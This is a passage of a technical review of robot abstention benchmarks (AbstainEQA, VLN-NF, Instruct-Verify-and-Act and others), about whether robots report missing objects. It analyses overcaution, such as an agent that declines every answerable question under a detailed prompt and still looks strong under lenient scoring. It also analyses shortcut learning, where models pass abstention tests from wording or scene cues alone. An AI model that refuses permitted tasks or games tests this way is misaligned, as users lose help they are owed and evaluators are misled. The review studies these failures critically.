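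### AbstainEQA: the same prompts with controls

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention with questions instead of commands. In embodied question answering, a robot answers questions about a building from video it has already recorded or by exploring. The AbstainEQA benchmark has 1,636 questions that the robot can't properly answer and, as controls, 1,636 that it can. For example, the robot can answer "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?" but can't properly answer "What is the object on the wall?" if several things hang there.

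The researchers first asked 50 people to watch videos of indoor scenes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer. This suggests that unanswerable questions are common, though people might ask different questions of a robot in their own homes.

AbstainEQA has five categories. Three correspond roughly to RoboAbstention's ambiguous referents, subjective intent and missing capability. A fourth covers information that the video doesn't contain, such as who put a vase on the table. The fifth, false presupposition, includes questions about missing objects, such as what the teddy bear on a bed is made of when there is no teddy bear there.

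The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.2% for people. It abstained on 39.7% of the questions with false presuppositions, where no other model exceeded 15%. Ambiguous referents were again especially hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 4.4% of those questions, and people abstained on 88.6%.

Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models that they could abstain. In a short prompt, they mention that a question may require abstention, and in a detailed one, they list the five categories with rules for each. They report precision and recall. Because answerable questions and those that call for abstention are equally common, readers can calculate from these figures how often each system wrongly declined an answerable question.

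| System and prompt | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no abstention prompt | 28.6% | about 9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 75.9% | about 58% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed prompt | 61.9% | about 41% | 60.4% |
| HM-EQA, no abstention prompt | 27.2% | about 21% | 53.3% |
| HM-EQA, short prompt | 81.5% | about 65% | 58.4% |
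| HM-EQA, detailed prompt | 99.5% | 100% | 49.7% |

HM-EQA, an agent that explores before it answers, was tested on 184 answerable and 184 unanswerable questions. With the detailed prompt, it declined 183 of the unanswerable questions and all 184 answerable ones. It would have looked nearly perfect under the scoring RoboAbstention uses for its planners, which does not penalize declining answerable questions.

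Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention rate rose from 28.6% to 75.9% with no improvement in telling the two kinds of question apart. It is a small model, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview may well have handled its new prompt more selectively. But without results on possible commands, it remains possible that at least part of Gemini's rise from 18.2% to 93.6% came from abstaining more often whether or not the command was possible.

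Even with controls, a model can score well for the wrong reason. After fine-tuning on AbstainEQA's questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable ones, and 89.1% of its abstentions were correct. A version trained and tested without images did about as well, and so did simple text classifiers. The models had learned that questions with words like "who" tend to be unanswerable, whatever the video shows.

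*Semantic Flip* (2026) describes another way to train robots to refuse, with synthetic unanswerable queries. It is meant partly for robot memory systems that return a map coordinate even when the query has no answer. The method reached an F1 score of 0.956 (a combination of precision and recall) on the SpaceReject test. A score like this is most convincing if it falls sharply without the images.

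RoboAbstention's templates could cause the same problem. A model could tell from phrases like "my favorite" and "without touching it" that it should abstain, without using the photograph, and Yeke and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to such patterns. Good controls would reuse the templates with scenes where the command is reasonable, such as "turn off the tap" when the tap is running or "give me the rubber duck" when there is a duck. The record from the first stage already lists objects that are present, so the researchers could generate many of these controls with their existing software, though they would still need to check the labels.

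### Newer models

RoboAbstention scores for models released since May 2026 don't seem to be public. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the successor to Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is better at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, but neither improvement shows whether the model would notice that a requested object is missing. Google DeepMind (2026) has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark closer to RoboAbstention because it partly measures whether a model can predict that a task is possible and ask for human help when it is uncertain.

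The closest evidence on newer models comes from Derner, who used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. His CATWAY software estimates how likely a command is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 3 points for carrying out an infeasible command, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Unlike RoboAbstention's score, this scoring separates asking from refusing and penalises false refusals.

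One of Derner's test sets, TRUST-NAV, has 91 clear commands, 39 ambiguous ones and 68 infeasible ones, many of which name objects that don't exist. Under his scoring, a robot that refused everything would average 2.43 penalty points per command, and one that always asked a question would average 0.80. Derner ran each of the three models in two configurations. In two of the six combinations, a simpler version of the software, which relied only on a vote among ten of the model's answers, never carried out a clear command. It averaged 0.49 points, about what a robot would get if it asked a needless question about every clear command and handled nearly everything else correctly. The full version averaged 0.13 and 0.09 in those two cases.

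Some of Derner's household commands are also closer to everyday mistakes than a request for a rubber duck in a kitchen. He wrote 150 infeasible commands that name a missing variety of something present, much like asking for green tea when there is only black. But his models read a text description that lists the relevant objects, so these commands don't test whether a planner would notice from a camera image that an object is missing.

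## Searching a room before reporting that the object is not there: VLN-NF

RoboAbstention's planners had only one photograph to check, but a robot in a room can look from other places before it reports that an object is missing. VLN-NF, a navigation benchmark that Su and colleagues released in April 2026, scores robots on both how they search and what they report.

### What an empty look is worth

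A robot can overlook a mug that is in the kitchen, so failing to see the mug lowers the probability that it is there but does not reduce it to zero. Bayes' rule gives the size of the drop.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the probability that the mug is in the kitchen is 6/7 before the robot looks, in line with the recall error of one in seven that Su and colleagues cite. Each look has a 70% chance of revealing a mug that is there, the looks are independent, and the detector never reports a mug that isn't there. The odds start at 6 to 1 in favour of the mug being in the kitchen. An empty look happens 30% of the time if the mug is there and every time if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.3:

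P(mug is there after n empty looks) = 6 × 0.3ⁿ / (6 × 0.3ⁿ + 1)

| Empty looks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the mug is there | 86% | 64% | 35% | 14% | 5% |

If the robot looks once and doesn't see the mug, the mug is still more likely to be in the kitchen than not, so a robot that reported it missing at that point would be wrong nearly two times in three.

This calculation holds only if the robot looks from different places. If the kettle hides the mug, every look from the same spot will miss the mug, and the probability stays at 64%.

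How long a robot should search also depends on how likely the object was to be there at the start. Half the commands in VLN-NF name a missing object, so a robot that had learned this would start with a 50% chance that the object is there and drop to 8% after two empty looks. Starting from 6/7, it would need four looks to get below 10%, and if users were right 99% of the time, it would need six. A robot that learned from the benchmark when to stop searching would probably give up too early in most homes.

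Some search methods never conclude that an object is missing. *Align While Search* (2025) describes an agent that tracks the probability that a household object is in each possible place. These probabilities add up to one and none of them covers the object being absent, so finding a cupboard empty only makes the other places more likely. The search ends when the agent finds the object or runs out of steps. The evaluation in *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) counts running out of steps as a failure, which is reasonable only if the object is always there.

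### Pairs of possible and impossible commands

VLN-NF uses Matterport3D, a collection of scanned buildings in which a simulated robot moves between fixed viewpoints, each with a panoramic photograph. Su and colleagues started from REVERIE, an existing set of instructions that name an object and where to find it but don't give the route.

GPT-3.5 wrote the impossible versions by replacing the object in each instruction with one that wasn't on the room's object list. It could change the verb to fit the new object but kept the rest of the wording. In the example it was given, "turn on the lamp nearest the bedroom door" became "take the mirror nearest the bedroom door". A detector then checked the room's panoramas. If it found the new object with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software excluded that object and tried another.

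The detector is needed because object lists have gaps. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes a navigation agent that stopped in front of a television but failed the task because that television was missing from the annotations and the nearest annotated one was 11.3 metres away. In VLN-NF, a missing annotation could make a possible command look impossible.

People also checked a random 5% of the data, which would be about 165 pairs, by looking through all the panoramas of each room. They found errors in fewer than 2%. This is good evidence that the missing objects are "absent" in the sense of not being visible from any viewpoint, but the rooms are photographs, so the robot can't open a cupboard to check inside.

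The two commands in a pair share a building, a starting point and a target room, so the possible command is a matched control for finding the room. It is a weaker control for recognising the object, because the two commands name different objects, such as a lamp and a mirror. GPT-3.5 may also choose some replacement objects more often than others, and a model trained on 2,362 such pairs could learn which objects tend to be missing. Running the models without images, as Wu and colleagues did with AbstainEQA, would show how much this knowledge helps.

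The main test has 718 pairs from ten buildings that aren't in the training data. At each step, the robot can move to a neighbouring viewpoint, stop and identify the object, or answer NOT-FOUND.

### How far the robot should search

Su and colleagues score a search by comparing it with a reference route. They obtain this route by one of two methods, depending on whether the instruction mentions a landmark.

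When the instruction names a landmark, as in "the mirror nearest the bedroom door", the software collects the viewpoints in the room from which the original lamp is visible and computes the shortest route through all of them. This keeps the search close to the place the user described, although one clear view of the wall by the door might be enough to rule out a mirror there.

Without a landmark, the route covers the whole room. At each step it goes to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most new objects, and it ends when every object has come into view or no unvisited neighbour is left. VLN-NF discards the pair if the route reveals less than 85% of the room's objects.

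The robot never sees either route. They serve as training examples and as a yardstick for the main score, Reach-Explore-Verify SPL (REV-SPL). SPL is a standard navigation score that gives full credit for reaching the goal by the shortest path and less for a detour. REV-SPL adds the search and the decision:

REV-SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢʳ Sᵢᵈ Cᵢ × [ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)] × min(1, pᵢ/ℓᵢ)

For each of the N episodes, Sʳ is 1 if the robot reaches the right room, and Sᵈ is 1 if it correctly decides between FOUND and NOT-FOUND. C is the share of the room's objects that came into view during the search. The robot's search has length p, and the reference route has length ℓ. The first length term penalises a search longer than the reference, and the second penalises a shorter one.

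Suppose the mirror is missing, the robot has reached the bedroom, and the reference route is 10 metres long. The lengths and shares in this table are invented.

| Search | Objects in view | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m, stops at the door | 30% | NOT-FOUND | 0 |
| 4 m | 50% | NOT-FOUND | 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| 10 m | 90% | NOT-FOUND | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.90 |
| 20 m | 100% | NOT-FOUND | 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
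| 10 m | 90% | FOUND | 0 |

### What the score rewards

A robot that answers NOT-FOUND to every command is right on 718 of the 1,436 commands, since half are impossible. Because of the length terms, it gets no credit for answering at the door without searching the room.

They don't stop a robot from scoring well by walking around and then giving the same answer every time. If it always reached the room, matched the reference length and saw 90% of the objects, it would score 45% without checking for the mirror. The best system Su and colleagues tested scored 6.1%. A real robot couldn't match the reference so exactly, because it doesn't know the route, but the comparison shows how heavily the score depends on the length of the search.

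The published formula also applies the search requirement when the requested object is in the room. A robot that sees the lamp from the doorway and stops has done what the user wanted, yet it appears to lose most or all of its score because its search was too short. It would be fairer to require a full search only before a NOT-FOUND answer, since a robot can find an object with one good view but needs many to rule it out.

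### Results

Su and colleagues compared their system, ROAM, with four others that they adapted to allow a NOT-FOUND answer. DUET is a navigation model trained on example routes. NavGPT gives a language model written descriptions of each view, and MapGPT adds a map described in words. In SoM-Gemini, Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses among numbered markers on the images. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second.

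| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Correct decisions among rooms reached | Objects in view | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| SoM-Gemini | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 82.8% | 5.6% |
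| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 82.1% | 6.1% |

Su and colleagues emphasise that ROAM's REV-SPL is 45% higher than DUET's, but the fourth column shows a smaller difference in accuracy once the robot reaches the room. ROAM was right in about two-thirds of the rooms it reached, and DUET was nearly as accurate. Always giving the same answer would have been right in about half. Most of ROAM's advantage in correct decisions comes from finding the room more often. If DUET had reached as many rooms as ROAM with GPT-3.5 and kept its own accuracy, it would have reached the room and decided correctly in about 37% of episodes, compared with ROAM's 37.6%.

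The GPT-4o version of ROAM made more correct decisions than the GPT-3.5 version but had a lower REV-SPL. Its average search was more than twice as long (22.0 versus 9.9). Most users would probably accept a slower robot that was right more often.

All the scores are very low. ROAM with GPT-3.5 reached the room and decided correctly in 37.6% of episodes, but its average score over all episodes was 6.1%, so those successes earned an average of only about 0.16 out of 1. It generally saw most of the objects in the room, so the length terms must account for most of the loss. Many of its searches were far shorter or far longer than the reference. The published scores combine possible and impossible commands, so they don't show how much of the loss came from robots that found a lamp quickly and stopped.

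### How ROAM searches

ROAM uses separate models for finding the room and searching it, because the two kinds of model fail at different things. DUET is fairly good at getting to a room but stops searching early, since the routes it learned from don't mark when a search is complete. The language models can predict where people tend to keep things but have trouble navigating to the room.

Gemini 1.5 Flash first extracts the room and object from the command. A version of DUET trained only on the journey to the room then guides the robot there. Once the robot is inside, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o takes over. At each viewpoint it receives a written description of the scene, a list of detected objects and the places the robot can go next.

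The software also estimates how far the robot could travel in each direction. It identifies the floor in the image and extends a line towards the next viewpoint in 10-centimetre steps until it meets an obstacle or a door frame. If the robot hasn't found the target, the prompt recommends the direction with more open space. It allows a "not found" answer once the robot has explored the whole room or is going in circles.

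An object detector can end the search at any viewpoint by reporting the target with a confidence of at least 0.75.

In tests that removed parts of the system, the robot reached the right room in 7.8% of episodes when GPT-3.5 controlled the whole trip. Adding the trained navigator raised this to 59.4%. Adding the distance estimates raised the share of objects in view from 79.2% to 82.1%, but the rate of reaching the room and deciding correctly rose only from 37.2% to 37.6%.

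### "Not found" in a room the robot never reached

ROAM sometimes answered NOT-FOUND when the object was in the room, which this report calls a false refusal. Su and colleagues found that in 55.7% of these cases, the robot had never reached the room. Another 31.0% came from uncertainty in recognising the object, and 13.3% from a poorly controlled search.

The largest group is odd because ROAM starts searching only after it enters the target room. If it never gets there, the trip ends when it runs out of steps, and the evaluation presumably counts it as NOT-FOUND. But a user needs to know whether the robot searched the room or never reached it. "I looked around the bedroom and there is no lamp" might lead them to look elsewhere, whereas "I couldn't get to the bedroom" leaves open whether the lamp is there. A third possible answer, for trips that never reach the room, would distinguish the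 two cases.

These percentages are shares of the false answers. Su and colleagues don't report how many there were, so readers can't tell from the shares how often ROAM refuses a possible command.

### Where to set the detector's threshold

False sightings from a low detection threshold matter more in a long search, because a single one can end it. If each look had a 5% chance of a false sighting, a robot would have about a 40% chance of at least one in ten independent looks. The Bayesian example above left out this risk by assuming that the detector never reports a mug that isn't there.

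In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) measured this problem with robots that search images they have already recorded. They made 100 queries in each of eight scanned apartments, and 30% of the queries named an object that wasn't there. SAM3 in the table is an object detector that first estimates whether the requested object is in the image.

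| Method | Absent objects correctly rejected | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads captions of five images | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM3 checks every image | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| SAM3 checks five images chosen by caption | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Language model reads captions and SAM3 results for five images | 77.5% | 78.3% |

The language model almost never rejected an absent object when it had only captions. Paul and colleagues allow it to infer objects that a caption doesn't mention, such as dish soap when the caption lists a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner. The inferred soap is much like the "implied but not listed" washing machine in HEAL. Allowing such inferences makes a model poor at reporting that the soap has run out.

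Checking every image with SAM3 produced more false sightings than checking five images, but it missed fewer of the objects that were there. Combining captions with SAM3 results produced fewer of both errors than checking every image. For VLN-NF, this suggests that a robot should choose its views well and verify what it sees, because extra looks can introduce errors.

A robot can also respond to an uncertain sighting by moving closer. *CLOSER* (2026) describes a system that classifies each possible target as "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and gathers more views of the uncertain ones. In one episode, a robot looking for a sofa was uncertain about an object it saw at step 34. Three steps later, a better view showed a bed, so the robot kept exploring and eventually found a sofa. With a single cut-off like ROAM's, the robot has to accept or ignore each sighting based on the view it already has.

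Mistaken sightings are common even when the object is always present. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) analysed 600 navigation episodes and found that wrong detections were the largest source of failure. In 72 episodes, the robot stopped at an object it had mistaken for the target.

### Newer models and required evidence

The language models in VLN-NF (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) were old by the time the benchmark appeared. They are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the low rates of reaching the room are probably weak evidence about current models. *Embodied Agents Take Control* reports that general-purpose models without navigation training can now rival policies that companies trained at large scale.

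*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Su and colleagues' ROAM, tested newer models on 250 tasks in simulated buildings. All the tasks are feasible, but some also require the robot to search before it answers. To count the mugs in a house, for example, the robot has to check the rooms without mugs and open a cupboard that might contain one. It succeeds only if its answer is right and it has made the required observations and interactions.

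GPT-6 Astra answered 73.2% of the tasks correctly, and 69.2% both correctly and with the required evidence. The older GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34.4% correctly but only 19.2% with the evidence as well, so nearly half of its correct answers lacked it. People answered 84 of 100 sampled tasks correctly, all with the required evidence.

This scoring method avoids some of the problems with REV-SPL. The search requirement is pass/fail, and extra searching doesn't lower a robot's score as long as the robot stays within its action limit. The requirement also depends on the task, so a robot that only has to find an object doesn't have to explore the rest of the room once it sees the object.

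More evidence didn't always lead to a right answer. Ran and colleagues also apply a stricter test of whether the robot had gathered roughly enough evidence to answer the question. GPT-6 Astra passed this test in 170 episodes but still answered wrongly in 27 of them, while people passed it in 73 and answered wrongly in 3. These tasks include judging distances and directions, so the results don't measure how well Astra would report a missing object. Testing current models on VLN-NF would be more informative.

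### After "not found"

When ROAM answers NOT-FOUND, the episode ends. Su and colleagues acknowledge that users may expect the robot to do more, such as ask a question or search somewhere else. Under the 2018 RoboCup@Home rules, robots earned most of the points for an erroneous command by finding such a solution.

To recover in this way, the robot has to decide when to leave. In *SOR-Nav* (2026), a supervisor first decides whether the evidence justifies leaving the current area, and only then compares other places to search. Otherwise the robot might leave for a promising room next door before it had finished searching the first one. VLN-NF could include this kind of recovery by placing the mirror in another room and giving credit for finding it, provided the robot also reported that it wasn't in the bedroom.

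*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) does give credit for recovery, though the missing target is a person. Language models control a small wheeled robot with a tray in a real office. In the "Notice Absence" task, a user writes that someone has given the robot butter and asks it to bring the butter over. The user has moved from the spot shown on the office map. To pass, the robot must notice this and either ask where the user is or keep looking elsewhere.

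None of the six models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, passed in any of their five attempts. All three people who operated the same robot remotely succeeded, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

Five attempts per model is very few, since a model that could do the task a quarter of the time would still have about a 24% chance of failing all five. But if the models often noticed the empty desk, it would be surprising for all 30 attempts to fail. Four of the models also completed two of their five attempts at a longer task that included delivering butter to the user's desk, so those four could reach the desk at least some of the time.

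The prompt may have contributed to the failures. It told the models that the office was very busy and that they should ask questions only if a task required it. A question was necessary or at least useful here, but a model could take the instruction as a reason to leave the butter at an empty desk. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of contextual awareness. Repeating the runs without that instruction would help separate the two explanations.

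### When the object is there but unavailable

A robot may also find what it was looking for but be unable to use it yet. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with DynAfford, a benchmark of simulated household tasks where the microwave may be in use, a pan may already have been used, or a cloth may be dirty. The paper, which shares some authors with VLN-NF, contrasts the two benchmarks. In VLN-NF the goal is invalid because the object is absent, whereas in DynAfford an action is temporarily infeasible.

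DynAfford has no impossible commands in this report's terms, because Chen and colleagues keep only tasks that remain solvable. The robot can wait for the microwave or wash the cloth and then carry on, so declining would be a false refusal. The benchmark also has matched control episodes, with the same kinds of instruction and success criteria, in which everything is available.

Their system, also called ADAPT, checks an object before the robot uses it. A vision-language model compares the current view with two reference pictures, one showing the object available and one showing it unavailable. If it classifies a microwave as in use, for example, a language model chooses what to do, such as waiting, and the robot then resumes its original plan. In one task, the robot had to microwave an egg and put it on the countertop. A planner called CAPEAM kept trying actions that couldn't work and failed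 after 797 steps. With ADAPT, the robot waited for the microwave and finished in 206 steps.

The average improvement was smaller. In unfamiliar rooms, ADAPT raised the success rate of CAPEAM from 19.4% to 21.1% and that of FILM, another planner, from 9.3% to 16.2%. In a separate comparison limited to episodes with unavailable objects, CAPEAM succeeded 6.2% of the time alone, 27.7% with ADAPT, and 46.2% with a set of rules that used each object's true state from the simulator. Better recognition of object states would therefore help considerably, but more than half the episodes failed even when the true states were available.

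Chen and colleagues switched ADAPT on only in episodes with unavailable objects, so the success rates don't show how often it would wait for a microwave that was free. Because every obstacle in DynAfford can be overcome, the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot would stop waiting for a broken microwave and tell the user.

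## Training a robot policy to say that an object is missing: Instruct-Verify-and-Act

A few paragraphs in the prompt made RoboAbstention's planners decline far more often. Prompting does much less for a VLA. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, put "if no task is given do not move" in front of empty, vague and nonsense commands. All six models they tested moved the arm anyway, in every episode. (*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests a prompt that asks the model to check the command's premises first.)

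Hsieh and colleagues instead trained the model that moves the arm so that it can also object to a command. They call their method Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA).

### A policy that can also write sentences

IVA builds on LLARVA, a VLA that generates its output one token at a time, as a language model does. A token is a small piece of text, such as a word or part of a number, so the same part of the model can produce either numbers for the motors or an English sentence.

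At each step, the software fills a fixed template with the type of robot, the control mode, the task and the arm's recent joint positions. In one example, the task is "open the middle bottle", but there is no bottle. LLARVA would respond with numbers, while IVA should respond that it couldn't find a bottle and ask whether the user means the middle drawer.

The researchers trained only LLARVA's decoder, which generates the output, and left its image and text encoders unchanged. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, for example, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

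Training raises the probability of each token in the correct response, whether the token is part of a joint velocity or of a sentence such as "I don't see a safe". Training took Hsieh and colleagues eight hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

### Plausible objects and absurd ones

The training data contain 800 episodes per task from RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The researchers added two kinds of false premise.

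| | Plausible object | Absurd object |
|---|---|---|
| What the scene contains | A jar | A chest of drawers |
| Command | "Close the blue safe" | "Open the top elephant" |
| Expected reply | There is no safe; do you mean the jar? | There is no elephant |
| What follows | The user can correct the command | The interaction ends |

In about 20% of the training episodes, the commands name an absurd object. In roughly another 65%, they name a plausible object that is absent, but only in a tenth of the steps. If all episodes were equally long, commands would name plausible absent objects in about 6.5% of the training steps.

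The training can change the command for only some of the steps because the software resends the whole prompt at each step. These changes make the training unlike a conversation, because the arm may already be reaching for the jar when a prompt suddenly mentions a safe. The image and recent joint positions could then help the model work out that "jar" is the right suggestion, but they wouldn't provide that clue if a user asked for a safe at the start.

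The distinction between the two kinds is also unclear. In one published example of a plausible mistake, the robot says it doesn't see a tree and asks whether the user means the jar, but few people would confuse a tree with a jar.

### Results on nine tasks

Hsieh and colleagues tested IVA on nine tasks, with 25 episodes each and the objects in random positions. They compared it with a version of LLARVA trained only on possible commands, which never flagged a false premise. IVA detected every command that named a plausible but absent object. The table gives the rest of the results.

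| Task | IVA: absurd objects detected | IVA: possible commands completed | LLARVA: possible commands completed | IVA: combined score | LLARVA: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off the grill | 100% | 16% | 4% | 58% | 2% |
| Open a drawer | 80% | 32% | 40% | 61% | 20% |
| Push buttons | 100% | 36% | 32% | 68% | 16% |
| Put money in a safe | 100% | 28% | 40% | 64% | 20% |
| Reach and drag | 100% | 60% | 44% | 80% | 22% |
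| Slide a block | 100% | 92% | 88% | 96% | 44% |
| Sweep into a dustpan | 100% | 88% | 60% | 94% | 30% |
| Turn a tap | 80% | 32% | 40% | 61% | 20% |
| Close a jar | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The averages in the paper don't all agree with these figures.

| Quantity | Stated in the paper | Recalculated from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of absurd objects | 97.78% (text) | 95.56% |
| Improvement in detection, both kinds together | 97.56% (abstract) | 97.78 points |
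| IVA's lead in combined score | 50.78% (abstract) | 50.89 points |
| Possible commands completed, IVA | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| Possible commands completed, LLARVA | 38.67% | 38.67% |

The differences are small and don't affect the conclusions. The wording of the abstract matters more. The 50.78% matches the lead in the combined score, which also counts possible commands, but the abstract presents it as an increase in successful responses to false premises.

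On possible commands, IVA succeeded in 96 of 225 episodes and LLARVA in 87. Hsieh and colleagues give margins of more than eight points either way and treat the difference as statistically insignificant. They call it a "slight drop", although IVA's figure is higher. If the episodes are independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 13, so the training did no large damage on average but could have caused a small loss.

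The experiment shows that a VLA can learn to object to commands, but not that this works better than having a separate vision-language model check the picture before the arm moves.

### A jar that the robot never closes

The combined score is the average of success on possible commands and detection of false premises, with the two kinds of false premise counting equally:

combined = ½ × [possible commands completed + ½ × (plausible detected + absurd detected)]

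For the jar task, this gives IVA ½ × [0% + ½ × (100% + 100%)] = 50%, even though it never completed the task. A policy that objected to every command and always suggested the right alternative would also score 50%. LLARVA's best combined score on any of the nine tasks is 44%.

Hsieh and colleagues included possible commands as controls, which RoboAbstention lacks, but they don't report how often IVA wrongly objected to one. A false refusal, such as "I don't see a jar" when the jar was there, would be scored as a failure, the same as dropping the lid. LLARVA, which cannot refuse, also failed all 25 jar episodes, so IVA probably failed them because the task is hard. For the drawer, safe and tap tasks, where IVA did worse than LLARVA, false refusals could explain some of the difference. The evaluation already classifies each of IVA's replies as accepting or objecting, so counting false refusals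 should have been easy.

### Is "do you mean the jar?" a question?

When a command names a plausible object that is absent, IVA gets credit if it redirects the command to the right object, and none if it attempts an impossible action. The test runs in a single pass with no reply from a user, so it shows that IVA can make the right suggestion, but not that it would wait for permission or accept "no".

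The reply is a real question only if the software keeps the arm still until the user agrees. Closing the jar is then a new command that the user has approved. If the arm moves when the user says nothing, the robot has made a substitution and announced it first. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't handle conversations with several turns.

The suggestion is also easier to get right in the test than in a house. Each RLBench scene is built around one task, so the object of that task is nearly always the best guess. A person who asks a household robot to close the blue safe probably means a safe, perhaps one in another room. IVA's statement that it doesn't see a safe would be more useful to that person than its suggestion.

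### Did the model learn absence or phrasing?

IVA could have detected many of these false premises without the image. The word "elephant", for example, presumably never appears in a possible RLBench command. "Close the blue safe" is less obvious because one of the nine tasks is to put money in a safe. But if "close" always goes with "jar" in the possible commands, a model can learn that "close the safe" is wrong regardless of the image.

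A better test would give the robot the same command in two scenes. Told to "close the jar", it should act when there is a jar and say that the jar is missing when the scene has only drawers. Hsieh and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't report a run without images, like the one that exposed the problem with AbstainEQA's training questions.

Jang and colleagues found a clear case of a policy learning the phrasing of commands. They fine-tuned the VLA GR00T N1.7 three times with different random seeds, replacing 15% of the commands with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and trained it to hold still for those. Across 1,800 episodes with an empty command, "do something" or "xxx", the three policies never completed a task, though the arm often drifted.

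The researchers then gave the policies normal-sounding commands that named absent objects. The robot started moving every time and completed some other task in 66–70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for a policy without the special training. The policies had learned to recognise inputs that don't look like commands. IVA's training did include absent objects, so IVA may not fail in the same way. Still, the result shows why testers should vary the scene as well as the words.

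The scene can also provide a shortcut. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) created impossible commands by using instructions from other sets of tasks in one simulated kitchen, where at least one named object was missing. It trained the arm to stay still for these commands and added a part that writes a short explanation and a verdict, which can block the arm.

In the first version, all the impossible commands came from that kitchen and all the possible ones from elsewhere, so the verdict part learned to recognise the kitchen. It blocked every episode there, including the possible ones, and gave reasons that cited objects the command hadn't mentioned. Yang and colleagues fixed this by adding possible commands in the same kitchen.

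They also had to reduce the weight of the written explanations in training. At full weight, learning to write them interfered with learning to move, and the robot completed only 6 of 20 feasible tasks even when the verdict part couldn't block it. At a twentieth of that weight, it completed all 20.

The final version blocked 166 of 180 impossible episodes and none of the 20 possible ones. It did nearly as well on combinations of command and scene that it hadn't seen in training (81 of 90) as on those it had (85 of 90). The arm also stayed still in the 14 episodes that the verdict part missed. When the policy blocked an episode, its explanation named the missing objects.

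This is better evidence than IVA's results that the model checks the scene. But the ten ordinary tasks in that kitchen all use the same objects, so the model may have memorised what the kitchen contains. A stronger test would be to remove the wine bottle and then give the usual command to put it on the rack.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) instead estimates how unfamiliar a combination of image and command is. The system acts on familiar tasks, reasons about ambiguous ones and halts when it encounters a physical or semantic anomaly. But unfamiliarity isn't the same as absence. A new mug may look unfamiliar even though the robot could pick it up, and a kitchen may look much the same without its usual mug.

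### Tests on physical robots

IVA has run only in simulation, and Hsieh and colleagues warn that differences in appearance, sensor noise and wording could make it less reliable on a real robot. The 2026 studies don't settle this, because Jang and colleagues used no physical robot, and Yang and colleagues ran ordinary tasks on four physical platforms but tested impossible commands in simulation. In tabletop tests on real arms for *Clutter-Resistant Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025), policies tended to grasp things even when the target was absent.

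The most relevant physical test comes from *RationalVLA*, which Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) published two months before the IVA paper. Hsieh and colleagues nevertheless describe their IVA paper as the first to explore false premises in VLAs. In RationalVLA, a vision-language model produces either a signal that guides a separate movement policy or a rejection that stops it.

Song and colleagues gave a real robot arm an impossible command followed by a possible one. In one task, they asked it to lift a watermelon that wasn't there and then put a pepper in a bowl. In another, they asked it to put a grape in a missing cup and then put a watermelon in a bowl. RationalVLA succeeded in 80% of 20 episodes on the first task and 70% of 20 on the second. It succeeded in 75% of episodes on a similar put-in-a-bowl task without an impossible command first, so most of the failures probably came from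 handling the objects.

The researchers also tested a setup missing from IVA's evaluation, in which GPT-4o checked each command before an ordinary policy acted. It succeeded only 15% of the time on one physical task and 5% on the other. These low rates may be mostly due to the wording of the possible commands rather than failures to detect missing objects. The wording was deliberately odd, such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" for lifting a watermelon, and the ordinary policy struggled to understand it.

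The two problems are easier to tell apart in the simulated results. The table shows how often each system completed the first task that was possible, with and without an impossible command before it.

| System | No impossible command first | Impossible command first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 65.2% | 43.7% | 21.5 points |
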